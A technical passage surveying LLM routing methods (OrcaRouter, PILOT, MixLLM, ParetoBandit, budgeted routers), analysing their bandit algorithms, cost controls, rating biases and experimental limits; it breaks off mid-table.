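Bao and colleagues tested OrcaRouter on a public leaderboard that Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *RouterArena*, built from 8,400 questions. Their subjects follow the Dewey Decimal system that libraries use to arrange books. The leaderboard's main score combines accuracy a with a cost score C:

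S = 100 × 1.1aC / (0.1a + C)

C is 1 for a router that costs $0.0044 per thousand questions and 0 for one that costs $200, and each doubling of the cost lowers C by the same amount. Delay and failures don't affect this score, and Bao and colleagues generally set those parts of the reward to zero in these experiments.

| Strategy | What it learned from | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Always DeepSeek-chat | Nothing | 70.31 |
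| LinUCB, cold start | Bandit feedback | 69.81 |
| Thompson sampling, cold start | Bandit feedback | 70.00 |
| Epsilon-greedy LinUCB, cold start | Bandit feedback | 70.71 |
| LinUCB after trying every model in turn, cold start | Bandit feedback | 70.74 |
| Leaderboard submission | Full information, then bandit feedback | 72.08 |
| Fit with default settings | Full information on the test questions | 73.54 |
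| Fit with tuned settings | Full information on the test questions | 74.05 |
| Oracle | Sees every model's result before choosing | 80.72 |

In a cold start, the router begins with no estimates. Thompson sampling explores by drawing a random value for each model from the range that model's data allow, then choosing the model with the highest value.

Bao and colleagues froze their submission, OrcaRouter-Adaptive, for the test, so it learned nothing from the 8,400 questions. The rise from about 70 to 72 therefore doesn't show a benefit from continued learning, despite the submission's name. The router learned only beforehand, first from a warm start on in-house prompts and then from simulated bandit feedback on prompts from another benchmark. The cold-started bandits also learned by simulation before the test. The submission beat the best of them by 1.34 points, which could be due to the warm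 start, the additional prompts or both.

Bao and colleagues report no comparison of the warm-started router before and after its bandit updates, so they don't show that the updates help. A test of learning after release would also need something to change during the run, such as prices, models or the mix of questions, but they kept the ten models and the set of questions fixed. The two full-information fits can't show that updates help either, because they were fitted to data that included the test questions.

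The cold-started bandits did no better, or only barely better, than a rule that always picks DeepSeek-chat. One likely reason is the number of features. A single pass over 5,000 prompts, spread evenly over ten models, gives about 500 rewards per model to estimate 424 coefficients. The bandits might do better in a real service with many more requests.

The submission's lead depends on how much weight the score gives to cost. The submission answered 75.54% of questions correctly at $1.00 per thousand questions, while DeepSeek-chat alone answered 70.27% correctly at $0.10. The 0.1 in the formula is the weight of cost relative to accuracy. If it were above about 0.16, always using DeepSeek-chat would score higher. Lu and colleagues chose the low weight because they think people generally value accuracy more than a small saving, but an operator with a tight budget could reasonably disagree.

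The submission was also unstable. RouterArena checks whether a router picks the same model after a question has been reworded or misspelt, and OrcaRouter scored only 22.62 out of 100. Bao and colleagues attribute this to small gaps between the top models' estimates. Settling near-ties in favour of the model with the higher average reward in training cut the share of paraphrases that changed the choice from 16.7% to 2.4%, but lost about 0.86 points of score. They don't explain the difference between the 16.7% rate and the score of 22.62, which are hard to reconcile.

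### Routing collapse

When Bao and colleagues removed the features that describe each request, OrcaRouter sent everything to DeepSeek-chat. Without features, each model has one fixed estimate, so the same model must win every time. With the features, all ten models stayed in use. But features don't guarantee variety, since the cold-started Thompson sampling version had all 424 of them and still used only about two models, sending 73% of questions to one.

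Other routers overuse expensive models. In *When LLM Routers Overpay*, Lai, Chen and Ye (2026) tested routers on RouterBench, a benchmark with eleven models. As the limit on the cost of a request rose, several routers ended up sending nearly every question to GPT-4. An oracle that broke ties in favour of the cheaper model used GPT-4 for fewer than 20% of questions. Moslem and Kelleher report that Lai and Ye first called this pattern "routing collapse".

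One reason is that on 94.7% of the RouterBench questions, at least two models with different prices did equally well. The other is how routers settle such ties. Lai and colleagues studied this by splitting each model's predicted score into its average over all questions and a remainder specific to the question. In a regression-based router, the expensive model had the higher score in 97.6% of ties. This figure was 98.6% with the averages alone and close to 50%, the level expected by chance, with the question-specific part alone. So the router had learned that GPT-4 is better in general and applied this even where it made no difference. Because the averages help when the models do differ in quality, the router that Lai and colleagues propose keeps them and learns to choose the cheaper model only when quality is about equal.

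OrcaRouter's reward does something similar by subtracting cost, which may be why it collapsed to a cheap model. Collapse to a cheap model can do more damage. *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing* (2026) describes routers trained on data in which the smallest model was the right choice 79.3% of the time. Whichever features they had, the routers picked that model almost every time, so their classification accuracy was about 79.3%. On medical exam questions, this policy got 39.2% right, while the best choice among the available models would have got about 83.3%.

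Routers can also use several models without adapting much to each question. *Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided* (2026) reports that current routers often send most questions from one source, such as a particular exam, to a single model, regardless of difficulty. It also reports that they send too few of the hardest questions to strong models. This is partly due to the routers' objective, since a strong model adds little expected accuracy for its price when it and the weaker model are both likely to fail.

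Retraining on deployment logs doesn't fix a router that has collapsed to one model, because the logs cover only that model. Exploration keeps some data coming in about the other models, which is an argument for online routers, although none of these experiments tests it on live traffic.

Collapse could also affect routers that use people's ratings. Lai and colleagues' result suggests that when models are about equally good on a question, a small difference in their average scores can determine nearly every choice. If the scores came from ratings, and one model was rated slightly higher because it flattered people, such a router could send it most of these questions, including those from users who would rather not be flattered.

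## PILOT: a router that learns from thumbs up and thumbs down

PILOT is an online router, which means it keeps exploring after release and learns from how people rate the answers. *Adaptive LLM Routing under Budget Constraints* (Panda, Magazine and colleagues, 2025) bases the design on news recommendation, because a router, like a news site, gets feedback only on the option it picked. The paper cites the Yahoo work for this parallel and builds on LinUCB, the algorithm from that work. It proposes using the thumbs up and thumbs down buttons that many chat products already have instead of clicks.

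PILOT is designed to maximize total reward over a set number of requests while staying within a budget. The reward is a score from 0 to 1 for the quality of each answer, and it can come from people or from an automatic check. It leaves out cost because a separate rule handles spending.

### Questions and models in one space

PILOT represents every question and every model as a vector (a list of numbers) in a shared space. It predicts that a model will do well on a question if their vectors point in similar directions. It measures similarity by the cosine of the angle between the vectors, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for opposite directions.

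Before release, Panda and colleagues build this space from Chatbot Arena votes. An existing OpenAI model turns each question into a vector, and PILOT learns a linear map ψ that moves these vectors into the shared space. If GPT-4 won the vote on a question, training pulls that question towards others that GPT-4 won and pushes it away from questions on which GPT-4 lost to a cheaper model.

Training then holds the map fixed and gives each model its own vector θ. The predicted probability that model i beats model j on question q is

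exp(cos(θᵢ, ψ(q))) / [exp(cos(θᵢ, ψ(q))) + exp(cos(θⱼ, ψ(q)))]

With cosines of 0.6 and 0.2, the predicted probability that model i wins is about 60%. Since cosines lie between −1 and 1, the predicted probability never exceeds 88%, even on questions where one model always wins.

On 500 votes held back from training, PILOT picked the winner 65.0% of the time and RouteLLM's matrix factorization 63.6%. The seven-vote difference could easily be chance. Neither is much better than random guessing, which suggests that it is hard to predict which answer people will prefer from the question alone.

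### Human votes as LinUCB's starting values

Ordinary LinUCB begins with an estimated reward of zero for every model. PILOT instead starts each model's two statistics at

A = λI and b = λθ_pref

where θ_pref is the model's vector from the Chatbot Arena votes and λ sets how far to trust it. The estimate A⁻¹b then equals θ_pref before anyone has rated anything. After that, each rating changes A and b by the usual LinUCB rule.

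Leaving out the features, as in the earlier example, shows what λ does. After n ratings, the estimate is

(λ × prior + sum of ratings) / (λ + n)

so the prior counts as λ imaginary ratings. Suppose the votes suggest 0.7 for a model, and its first three users all press thumbs down. With λ at 2, the estimate falls to 0.28. With λ at 10, it falls only to 0.54. A large λ also shrinks the exploration bonus, because the router acts as if it already had some data.

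Panda and colleagues set λ for each model to the inverse of its accuracy in pretraining, so an accuracy of 0.8 gives a λ of 1.25 and an accuracy of 0.5 gives a λ of 2. These are weak priors, worth one or two ratings on any one type of question. They are strongest for the least accurate models, which is the reverse of what one might expect, and the paper doesn't explain why.

Another oddity of PILOT's selection rule is that, as printed, it takes the cosine between the question's vector and the model's vector, whereas standard LinUCB takes their dot product. The cosine ignores the length of the model's vector, so two models whose vectors pointed the same way would have equal estimates even if one earned twice the reward on every question.

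A prior from human votes helps only if the votes are a good guide to the later ratings. Panda and colleagues prove a version of this for OFUL, a close relative of LinUCB with better-understood theory. Let θ* be the true vector that determines rewards. Starting from θ_pref gives a smaller bound on regret than starting from zero if

‖θ_pref − θ*‖ ≤ ‖θ*‖

meaning that the prior is at least as close to the truth as zero is. If both vectors have length 1, this holds when the angle between them is at most 60 degrees, so even a rough prior passes. The bound, leaving out some constants, is √T × (√λ × distance from the start to the truth + a term for noise). A better start reduces the distance, but regret still grows at about the same rate and the noise term stays the same. The proof also assumes that the operator knows the distance, or at least an upper limit on it.

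The condition could fail if people's votes and the later reward measure different things. RouteLLM's vote-trained routers had this problem with exam questions.

### A knapsack rule for spending

The spending rule comes from the online knapsack problem, in which items arrive one at a time and you must decide on each before seeing the rest. For PILOT, each request offers a set of items, one per model, with the expected reward as the value and the estimated price as the weight. The rule sets a minimum reward per dollar that rises as the money runs out:

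minimum = (L/e) × (U·e/L)^z

Here z is the share of the budget already spent, and L and U are the lowest and highest rewards per dollar that the operator expects. PILOT picks the model with the highest expected reward among those that meet the minimum.

Suppose L is 50 and U is 5,000. A strong model has an expected reward of 0.9 and costs 1 cent, which gives a reward of 90 per dollar. A cheap model has an expected reward of 0.7 and costs 0.02 cents, which gives 3,500 per dollar.

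| Share of budget spent | Minimum reward per dollar | Models allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 18 | Both |
| 25% | 75 | Both |
| 50% | 303 | Cheap only |
| 75% | 1,231 | Cheap only |
| 100% | 5,000 | Neither |

The strong model is no longer eligible once 28% of the money is spent. This could leave money unspent, so Panda and colleagues split the requests into batches, give each batch its own budget and carry any surplus forward. If no model meets the minimum, the router divides the remaining money by the remaining requests in the batch and picks the best model that costs no more than the result.

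This rule requires the number of requests to be known in advance, so it suits a customer with a fixed quota better than a service with open-ended traffic. It also doesn't apply while PILOT is learning. Panda and colleagues list this as a limitation, since an operator could spend a lot on exploration before the budget takes effect.

### What the experiments measured

The rewards in these experiments came from RouterBench rather than from users. RouterBench holds 36,497 recorded questions with a score and a cost for each of eleven models. The scores come from exact matching against a known answer or from GPT-4's ratings, depending on the task.

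Panda and colleagues used 1,000 questions for tuning and split the rest ten to one, as in the Yahoo experiments. PILOT learned on about 32,270 questions, seeing only the chosen model's score for each. It then chose models for the other 3,227 using its best estimates, with no exploration. A live service could similarly explore on a fraction of its traffic and send the rest to the model that currently looks best.

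On the full set of tasks, PILOT reached 93% of GPT-4's performance at 25% of its cost. On MMLU alone, it reached 86% at 27% of the cost. It also beat a method that only explores, a method that alternates between exploring and exploiting, plain LinUCB, and random choice, even though all four used PILOT's spending rule. The next table shows how much of the performance came from the votes and how much from learning online.

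| Budget | Votes only | Votes, then 10% of the online data | PILOT | LinUCB without votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1.00 | 0.34 | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| $1.50 | 0.34 | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| $2.00 | 0.35 | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| $3.00 | 0.38 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.68 |

The votes-only router scores little more than half as much as the others, though Panda and colleagues describe it as a strong foundation. Most of PILOT's performance came from online feedback. The votes helped mainly by speeding up learning. With them, PILOT needed only a tenth of the online data to match LinUCB at the smallest budget, and it finished three to five points ahead. But on the 1,000 tuning questions, where a good start should matter most, LinUCB did slightly better than PILOT at three of the four exploration weights tried and was 0.001 behind at the other.

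The spending rule did well against a fixed penalty on cost, even though Panda and colleagues chose that penalty in hindsight for each budget. At a budget of $0.25, PILOT's rule scored 0.656 and the fixed penalty scored 0.608. At $1.00, they were about equal. But PILOT's score at $1.00 is 0.724 in this comparison and 0.63 in the table above, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

PILOT's choice of model closely followed the type of task. It sent 94% of the GSM8K maths problems to the first version of Claude, and about 90% of the questions from MMLU and from a science exam to GPT-4. This seems sensible on average, since that version of Claude was cheap and strong at maths. But *Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided* criticizes a similar practice, in which routers choose a model by a question's source rather than its difficulty.

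One experiment tests whether PILOT can adapt when the questions change, which the OrcaRouter experiments did not test. Panda and colleagues switched the stream of questions from MMLU to GSM8K partway through. PILOT explored more at the switch and then settled, and 5,000 requests later it had adapted, as measured by its average reward. HybridLLM, a frozen router trained on full information, did not adapt. This is reasonable evidence that a bandit can adapt to a change in the questions, at least when it gets a score for every answer.

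### Learning from ratings by policy gradient

LinUCB estimates each model's reward and then picks a model. A policy-gradient router adjusts the probabilities of its choices directly, as YouTube's REINFORCE recommender did. *MixLLM* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) combines the two approaches. It has separate predictors of quality and answer length for each model, so an operator can add a model without retraining the other models' predictors. It scores each model by predicted quality and cost, adds a bonus for uncertainty and subtracts a penalty for long waiting times.

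After release, a measured score for the chosen model's answer can update that model's predictors. But users usually provide only "good" or "not good", which Wang and colleagues consider too crude for this. They add a small neural network that gives every model a second score, based on users' ratings alone. These scores imply a probability π for each model, and a rating r for the chosen model m changes the network's parameters in proportion to

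r · ∇ log π(m | question)

In the paper, this update has a minus sign, which would make well-rated choices less likely. The sign is presumably a mistake, since the stated aim is to maximize the expected rating. The router adds the second score to the first, and gives the second more weight when the network's scores vary little between models.

If "good" is coded as 1 and "not good" as 0, a bad rating multiplies the update by zero, so the router learns only from good ratings. Suppose that 60% of users like Model A's answers and 80% would like Model B's, but the router currently prefers A. Every good rating for A makes A more likely and B less likely, and B gets no chance to earn ratings. The usual policy-gradient method avoids this by picking models at random according to π, so it sometimes picks B. MixLLM instead picks the model with the highest combined score, so the uncertainty bonus is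 its main protection against getting stuck.

BaRP, the frozen router by Wei and colleagues, instead handles bad outcomes by subtracting the average reward of the current training batch from each reward. If the average is 0.5, a reward of 0.3 counts as −0.2 and makes that choice less likely. BaRP also draws its choices at random during training, and an extra term in its objective discourages it from settling on one model too early.

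The preference weights that BaRP takes as input also define its reward, w_q × quality − w_c × cost, where the two weights add up to 1. Training uses a new random pair of weights for every question, so one router learns the full range of trade-offs, from the best answer at any price to the cheapest. Raising the weight on cost from 0.2 to 0.8 cut the average cost by about four fifths, while quality fell gradually.

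Neither MixLLM nor BaRP learned from real users. Wang and colleagues used RouterBench for MixLLM, and they left its online learning out of their comparison with other routers because those routers had none. BaRP's feedback came from benchmark logs.

### Routers that learn one user's taste

PILOT keeps one set of statistics for all users, and its context contains only the question, so two people who ask the same thing under the same budget get the same model. Panda and colleagues nevertheless describe its choices as personalized. BaRP can give each user a different trade-off between quality and cost, but someone has to set the trade-off.

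*Chance-Constrained Personalized LLM Routing with Online Preference Learning* (Anjarlekar, Etesami and Srikant, 2026) describes a router that learns a separate set of preferences for each user from her own feedback. It uses a logistic model of features of the question and the candidate model to predict the probability that an answer will satisfy her. It aims to spend as little as possible while keeping a 95% probability of satisfying her on at least, say, 80% of requests.

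For this, the average has to be about 82%, according to Anjarlekar and colleagues' formula. If each answer had exactly an 80% chance of satisfying her, the router would miss the target over 1,000 requests about half the time.

The router keeps a running measure λ (unrelated to PILOT's λ) of how far it has fallen behind, and picks the model with the lowest value of

cost − λ × estimated chance of satisfaction

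where the estimate includes an exploration bonus. Take a cheap model with a cost of 0.1 and an estimate of 0.70, and a strong one with a cost of 0.8 and an estimate of 0.95. The router picks the cheap model until λ passes 2.8, then switches to the strong one. Each unsatisfactory answer raises λ and each satisfactory one lowers it. With the settings for 1,000 requests, it takes between five and six good answers to cancel one bad one.

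In one test, three simulated users with different preferences sent the same requests. A router that kept separate estimates for each user spent less than one that pooled their feedback, and both met the satisfaction target. Another test used five real models' answers to 100 real questions. A judge model graded each answer on six qualities, including correctness, clarity and conciseness, and a fixed formula turned the grades into simulated satisfaction. Each user's taste was represented by a fixed set of weights on those qualities.

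The theory also requires a fallback model whose satisfaction rate is known and above the target. In the experiments, Anjarlekar and colleagues shrank the exploration bonus to 0.5% of its theoretical size because the full bonus was far too conservative. Their proof doesn't cover the smaller bonus, although the router met the target with it in nearly all simulated trials.

A personalized router uses information about the user, as a recommender does. Yahoo's system got most of its improvement from such information. A personalized router can also adapt to each user's weaknesses. If half of a service's users reward flattery and half dislike it, a router that learns from everyone's feedback together has to compromise. A personalized router would spare the people who dislike flattery, but would repeatedly send the others to the flattering model.

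But the objective matters more than the personalization. PILOT is designed to maximize the total rating, so it can always gain by pleasing people more. Anjarlekar and colleagues' router is designed to minimize spending once satisfaction reaches a target. When a user is comfortably above the target, the router moves her to cheaper models, which a system built to increase engagement would be unlikely to do. Its weakness is that a user who rates every answer as bad pushes λ up until she always gets the fallback model, which will often be the expensive one. Neither router is rewarded for return visits.

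### Who rates, and what a thumbs up records

A personal router needs a lot of feedback from each person. The simulated users rated every answer, for up to 2,000 requests. A real user who asks ten questions a day and rates one answer in a hundred would need about 27 years to provide 1,000 ratings. Pooling ratings from many users provides enough feedback, but the router then learns the average taste of the people who rate.

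Those people may not be typical, and their reasons for rating can depend on the model. Suppose two models each answer 1,000 requests. Model A satisfies 800 users and Model B satisfies 700. With either model, one in ten dissatisfied users presses thumbs down. Among satisfied users, 2% press thumbs up for Model A, but 5% do for Model B because it has a warmer tone.

| | Satisfied users | Thumbs up | Thumbs down | Share of ratings that are positive |
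|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 800 | 16 | 20 | 44% |
| Model B | 700 | 35 | 30 | 54% |

A router that learns from these ratings will rank Model B higher, even though Model B satisfies fewer people. More traffic won't help, because every new batch of ratings has the same bias. Exploration won't help either, because it corrects for too little data about a model, not for data that misrepresents it. If the two models drew ratings at the same rates, with 2% of satisfied users pressing thumbs up for each, 32% of Model B's ratings would be thumbs up and the router would rank the models correctly. So the tendency of unhappy people to rate more often does little harm, as long as it is equally strong for every model.

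Even if the ratings are representative, a thumbs up shows only that a user approved of one answer when she read it. She hasn't seen what the other models would have written. She may not know that the medical advice is wrong or that the code will fail later, and she may be rewarding speed, a confident tone or flattery. The Chatbot Arena votes in PILOT's prior are somewhat more informative because the voters saw two answers side by side, but they may not have been able to check the facts either.

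An operator can also infer satisfaction from users' behavior, without a rating button. Moslem and Kelleher describe a method that treats a repeated question as a sign of dissatisfaction. This provides more data, but people also repeat questions out of curiosity or because the connection failed.

*Online Learning with LLM Experts from Limited Feedback* assumes that users generally don't rate answers. Its router has a limited budget for grades, which come from people or from a stronger model acting as judge. It requests grades for the past answers that would reduce its uncertainty most.

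In a simulation with six models and 60,000 requests, a router that obtained 1,000 grades lost 3,583 points of reward compared with always choosing the best model. With 20,000 grades, it lost 1,568. A simpler router that could only ask for a grade on the current answer lost 3,790 and 2,091 points, respectively, with the same numbers of grades. Choosing which answers to grade therefore helped more when more grades were available. This approach requires the operator to store past answers.

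When the operator pays for grades, the router decides which answers to grade, which removes the bias that comes from only some users choosing to rate. Paid grades also move the reward away from what users like and towards the grader's standards, so the router is less like a recommender trained on clicks. The operator can give the grader more time and information than a user has. But a judge model has its own biases, and it can't measure whether the answer was useful to the person who asked.

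*Correlation-Aware Contextual Bandits with Surrogate Rewards for LLM Routing* describes a way to learn more from each rating. A predictor trained on past data estimates rewards for some of the models that the router didn't choose. In theory, with ten models and four such estimates per request, the router loses about as much reward to exploration as it would with two models. Poor estimates can make routing worse, so one version of the algorithm also runs an ordinary bandit and shifts towards whichever performs better. Both versions still need a real reward for the chosen model on every request, so they don't solve the problem of users who never rate.

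### What recorded prompts cannot show

None of these papers reports a test on ratings from a router's own live users. The Chatbot Arena votes come from real people, but no router chose the models they compared. The other tests use replay evaluation or simulation. *Reward-Based Online LLM Routing via NeuralUCB* explains that live experiments cost too much. It instead ran its router through RouterBench in 20 slices, retraining it after each one.

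Auto-induced distributional shift can't appear in replay, whatever the algorithm. Even if a router sends every maths problem to a model that gets them wrong, the maths problems keep coming at the same rate. The theory also leaves out this shift, because Anjarlekar and colleagues assume that each prompt is an independent draw from a fixed distribution.

The experimenters planned PILOT's switch from MMLU to GSM8K, and it would have happened with any router, so it is not an exception. MixLLM's simulation comes slightly closer. When the router sends many requests to one model, that model's waiting time grows, which affects the router's later choices. This effect comes from busy servers, though, and not from anything users do.

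Replay can also overstate how well an online router would correct its mistakes. Suppose a router wrongly estimates that a cheap model is good at maths. In replay, hundreds more maths problems arrive, and the model's low scores bring the estimate down. But if half of the real maths users leave after each wrong answer, the router gets far fewer low scores to learn from and may keep its mistaken estimate for a long time. The experiments with static benchmarks can't reveal this failure, and *Online Learning with LLM Experts from Limited Feedback* acknowledges that such tests may not capture changes in user behaviour.

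## ParetoBandit: a router that steers by its own spending

Taberner-Miller's ParetoBandit has a ceiling on the average cost per request, so it can run indefinitely, whereas PILOT has a fixed budget for a known number of requests. The ceiling also applies while the router is still learning.

### Two kinds of feedback

After each request, ParetoBandit receives a reward, which is a quality score from 0 to 1, and the cost in dollars. The reward updates the chosen model's statistics much as in LinUCB. The cost updates a penalty on expensive models but doesn't change the quality estimates. The reward may arrive hours after the cost, so ParetoBandit stores each request's context vector until then.

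Both kinds of feedback affect the next choice through the selection rule. For every model the router computes

score = θᵀx + α√v − (0.3 + λ) · p

The first two terms are the estimated quality and the uncertainty bonus. The variable p is the model's price on a logarithmic scale, which is 0 for Llama, 0.333 for Mistral and 0.583 for Gemini. The adjustable penalty is λ, and 0.3 is a default penalty that applies even when spending is low.

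Suppose the estimates equal the models' average quality, and ignore the bonus. With λ at zero, Mistral scores 0.923 − 0.3 × 0.333 = 0.823, Llama scores 0.793 and Gemini 0.757, so an average request goes to Mistral. Once λ passes about 0.09, such a request goes to Llama instead.

After each request the router updates its smoothed cost s and then the penalty:

s ← 0.95 · s + 0.05 · c

λ ← λ + 0.05 · (s/B − 1), kept between 0 and 5

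Here c is the cost of the latest request and B is the ceiling. If smoothed spending is twice the ceiling, s/B − 1 equals 1, and λ rises by 0.05 per request while that lasts. If λ starts at zero, two such requests are enough to move the average request from Mistral to Llama. If smoothed spending is half the ceiling, λ falls by 0.025 per request.

### One user's question, another user's model

While λ is above zero, a second rule removes every model whose price is higher than

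highest price in the pool / (1 + λ)

Any positive penalty, however small, excludes Gemini, the most expensive model, because the rule divides the highest price in the pool by more than 1 and Gemini's price is above the result. Taberner-Miller presents the rule as a backup to the gradual penalty, but for Gemini it works as an on/off switch. Mistral stays available until λ reaches about 4.6.

All users share one λ. Suppose the ceiling is 0.066 cents per request, smoothed spending is at the ceiling and λ is zero. One user's question goes to Gemini and costs 1.5 cents, about 23 times the ceiling. Smoothed spending jumps to 2.1 times the ceiling and λ rises to 0.054. The next user can't get Gemini, however hard her question is. Even if every later request went to Llama, λ would keep rising to about 0.38 and take around 35 requests to return to zero.

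So two people who ask the same question a minute apart can get different models because of what a stranger asked in between. Any shared budget, including PILOT's, has some effect of this kind. The rule also doesn't compare the two users' needs. A user gets Gemini if λ is zero when they ask and the score is high enough. An operator could avoid the problem by giving each customer a separate ceiling and penalty.

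### Forgetting old scores

Ordinary LinUCB weights all past scores equally, while ParetoBandit gives older scores less weight. Before adding a new score to a model's statistics, ParetoBandit multiplies the old matrix A and vector b by 0.997 once for every request since that model's last update. A score from 333 requests ago then counts for 37% of its original weight, and one from 1,000 requests ago for 5%. The total weight of all past requests levels off at 1/(1 − 0.997), or about 333, which is the router's effective memory.

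Suppose a model's long-standing average score of 0.92 drops to 0.75, and the model keeps answering every request. After 231 requests, ParetoBandit's estimate has fallen halfway, to 0.835. A LinUCB router with 1,000 old scores would still have an estimate of 0.888, and would need 1,000 new scores to reach 0.835.

Forgetting can't correct the estimate of a model that gets no requests. It multiplies A and b by the same number, which leaves A⁻¹b unchanged, so a bad estimate persists until the router tries that model again. ParetoBandit therefore enlarges the uncertainty bonus of neglected models, by up to 14 times. The bonus grows slowly, reaching only about 2.5 times its normal size after 608 requests without use, and the exploration weight of 0.01 makes it small to begin with. Taberner-Miller acknowledges that under a budget the cost penalty can outweigh the bonus, and that forgetting accounts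 for most of the router's adaptation.

Taberner-Miller chose a forgetting factor of 0.997 by scoring each setting both under stable conditions and on a simulated failure, which makes the tuning a small outer loop. Tuning for stable conditions alone would have selected no forgetting.

The router's starting estimates come from 8,374 training prompts and carry the same weight as 1,164 scores per model, compared with one or two in PILOT. At the tightest ceiling, they cut regret over the test from 213 to 161. Estimates from a single exam or a single set of maths problems also worked better than starting with none. The only estimates that did harm were deliberately reversed, with the rewards of Llama and Gemini swapped. At a weight of 1,000 scores, these raised regret by 37%.

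### When prices change

Taberner-Miller tested ParetoBandit on 1,824 recorded prompts and three models, and repeated each experiment with 20 random seeds. When prices were stable, average cost never exceeded any of seven ceilings by more than 0.4%.

The gain from choosing a model for each prompt was much smaller. At a ceiling of 0.023 cents, the router reached 92% of Gemini's quality for 2% of its cost by sending 56% of requests to Llama and 44% to Mistral. But picking between them at random in the same proportions would reach about 91%. When the ceiling was too high to matter, the router got 96.4% of the best possible score, while always using Gemini would have got 96.8%. The experiments mainly support the budget control.

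The next test had three phases of 608 requests each. In the second phase, Gemini's price fell to ten cents per million tokens, about the same as Llama's, and in the third it returned to its old level. The table gives the average cost as a multiple of the ceiling.

| Ceiling per request | Version | Normal prices | Gemini cheap | Prices restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.030 cents | ParetoBandit | 1.01 | 0.95 | 1.04 |
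| 0.030 cents | Forgetting, no adjustable penalty | 2.62 | 0.88 | 5.50 |
| 0.030 cents | Neither | 1.07 | 0.89 | 1.09 |
| 0.066 cents | ParetoBandit | 0.99 | 0.65 | 1.00 |
| 0.066 cents | Forgetting, no adjustable penalty | 1.50 | 0.43 | 4.13 |
| 0.066 cents | Neither | 0.57 | 0.40 | 0.61 |
| 0.19 cents | ParetoBandit | 0.96 | 0.23 | 0.95 |
| 0.19 cents | Forgetting, no adjustable penalty | 3.08 | 0.17 | 4.93 |
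| 0.19 cents | Neither | 3.07 | 0.14 | 3.26 |

ParetoBandit's worst overshoot was 4%, ten times the figure the paper's abstract gives for stable prices. It also used the cheap phase to raise quality, by 0.071 at the tightest ceiling, where Gemini had been least affordable, and by 0.018 at the loosest.

Without the adjustable penalty, the forgetting router spent up to 5.50 times the ceiling. Forgetting makes a router less certain about every model, which raises the bonus on expensive ones, and this version had only the fixed penalty to offset it. The version with neither feature stayed near the tightest ceiling, but it spent about 40% less than the middle one and overshot the loosest threefold, so its one good result looks like luck. Even a router that received each price change as it happened still spent 2.14 times the middle ceiling after Gemini's price went back up.

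According to ParetoBandit's *API Reference*, forgetting is on by default at 0.997, but the component that adjusts the penalty is absent unless the operator supplies one. An installation with default settings therefore resembles the version that overspent most.

### When a model gets worse without warning

In another test, Mistral's average score fell by about 18%, to 0.75, while its price stayed the same, so ParetoBandit could detect the drop only from the rewards. At the middle ceiling, it cut Mistral's share of requests from 71% to 50%.

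The router responded only weakly. It still sent Mistral half of all requests, although Mistral's average quality had fallen to 0.75, below Llama's 0.793, and Mistral cost about 18 times as much. Some prompts may still have favoured Mistral, and the router needed part of the phase to learn, but half is still a lot. After Mistral recovered, its share rose only to 54% over the next 608 requests, and the router's average quality reached 97.5% of its original level.

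Taberner-Miller repeated the test with other degrees of damage. If 97% of the original quality counts as a full recovery, 608 requests after the repair were enough for losses of up to about 17%, and 1,216 were enough for losses of up to about 30%. For larger losses, she suggests operators wait longer or demote the model by hand.

ParetoBandit can also add new models while running. It sends each new model 20 requests regardless of its score, then applies the normal rule. When the new model was Gemini-2.5-Flash, a cheaper relative of Gemini-2.5-Pro, the router adopted it within about 142 requests in all 80 runs, though its share of requests settled at only 4% to 10%. When Taberner-Miller gave the new model low quality scores instead, the router rejected it in every run, but users still received its answers to the 20 trial requests.

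### One judge in place of the users

The rewards came from a language model, DeepSeek-R1, rather than from people. It scored each answer's reasoning, adherence to instructions and clarity. Taberner-Miller checked 2,000 prompts with two other judges, GPT-4.1-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Both ranked the three models in the same order on average, but each agreed with DeepSeek-R1 about the best model for a given prompt only around half the time.

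Taberner-Miller thinks these disagreements matter little, because DeepSeek-R1's choices still achieved at least 97.4% of the best possible score under either of the other judges. But using Gemini for every prompt would have scored slightly higher than choosing a model for each one, with 98.5% under GPT-4.1-mini and 97.9% under Claude. A router that learns from a single judge therefore partly learns preferences that other judges don't share.

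The forgetting rule would also work less well with real ratings. In the tests, every request produced a score. But ParetoBandit measures its memory in requests, so if only one user in a hundred leaves a rating, a memory of 333 requests holds about three ratings, or one per model. An operator would have to slow the forgetting considerably, and the router would then take far longer to detect that a model had got worse. Taberner-Miller lists sparse and noisy human feedback among the conditions the experiments did not test, and names live deployment as the next step.

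### A budget that can run out

A ceiling on average cost is of little use to someone with a prepaid balance, such as a developer whose service stops once she has spent her $100 for the month. Qin, Yu and colleagues (2026) study this case in *Pathwise-Budgeted LLM Routing*. Their router has a fixed budget and a known number of tasks, and it aims to solve as many as possible. The cost of a call is known only when the answer is complete, because providers charge by length. After a wrong answer, the router can try again, up to four calls per task, or move on. Service ends after the call that uses up the budget.

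An example with two models shows why average cost is a poor guide here. A predictable model always costs 4 and solves 75% of tasks. A risky model solves every task and usually costs 1, but one call in five costs 9, which exceeds the budget of 7.5. The risky model has the higher success rate and the lower average cost (2.6), so any rule that penalizes average cost at a fixed rate will pick it.

| Tasks left | Expected tasks solved, starting with the risky model | Expected tasks solved, starting with the predictable model |
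|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.80 | 1.75 |
| 3 | 2.44 | 2.55 |
| 7 | 3.95 | 3.70 |

These figures assume the best possible choices after the first. With two tasks left, an unexpectedly expensive call does little harm because so little work remains. With three, starting with the predictable model is worth its price. With seven, the predictable model uses up money that could have paid for several cheap calls. The right choice depends on how many tasks remain, which ParetoBandit's formulas don't include.

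Qin and colleagues built a router called ADP-HT that does use it. ADP-HT takes an optimistic estimate of each model's chance of solving the task and subtracts a penalty based on a cautious estimate of the model's cost. The penalty also depends on recent spending and on the money left per remaining task. To estimate the cost, the router estimates how likely the answer is to exceed each of a few set lengths, which is easier than predicting its exact length.

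They compared ADP-HT with their own adaptation of ParetoBandit on 400 maths problems from MATH500 and 358 science questions from GPQA, using real calls to five models. The table gives the average number of tasks solved over five runs.

| Budget | MATH500, ADP-HT | MATH500, ParetoBandit | GPQA, ADP-HT | GPQA, ParetoBandit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.025 | 216.2 | 79.6 | 85.0 | 26.8 |
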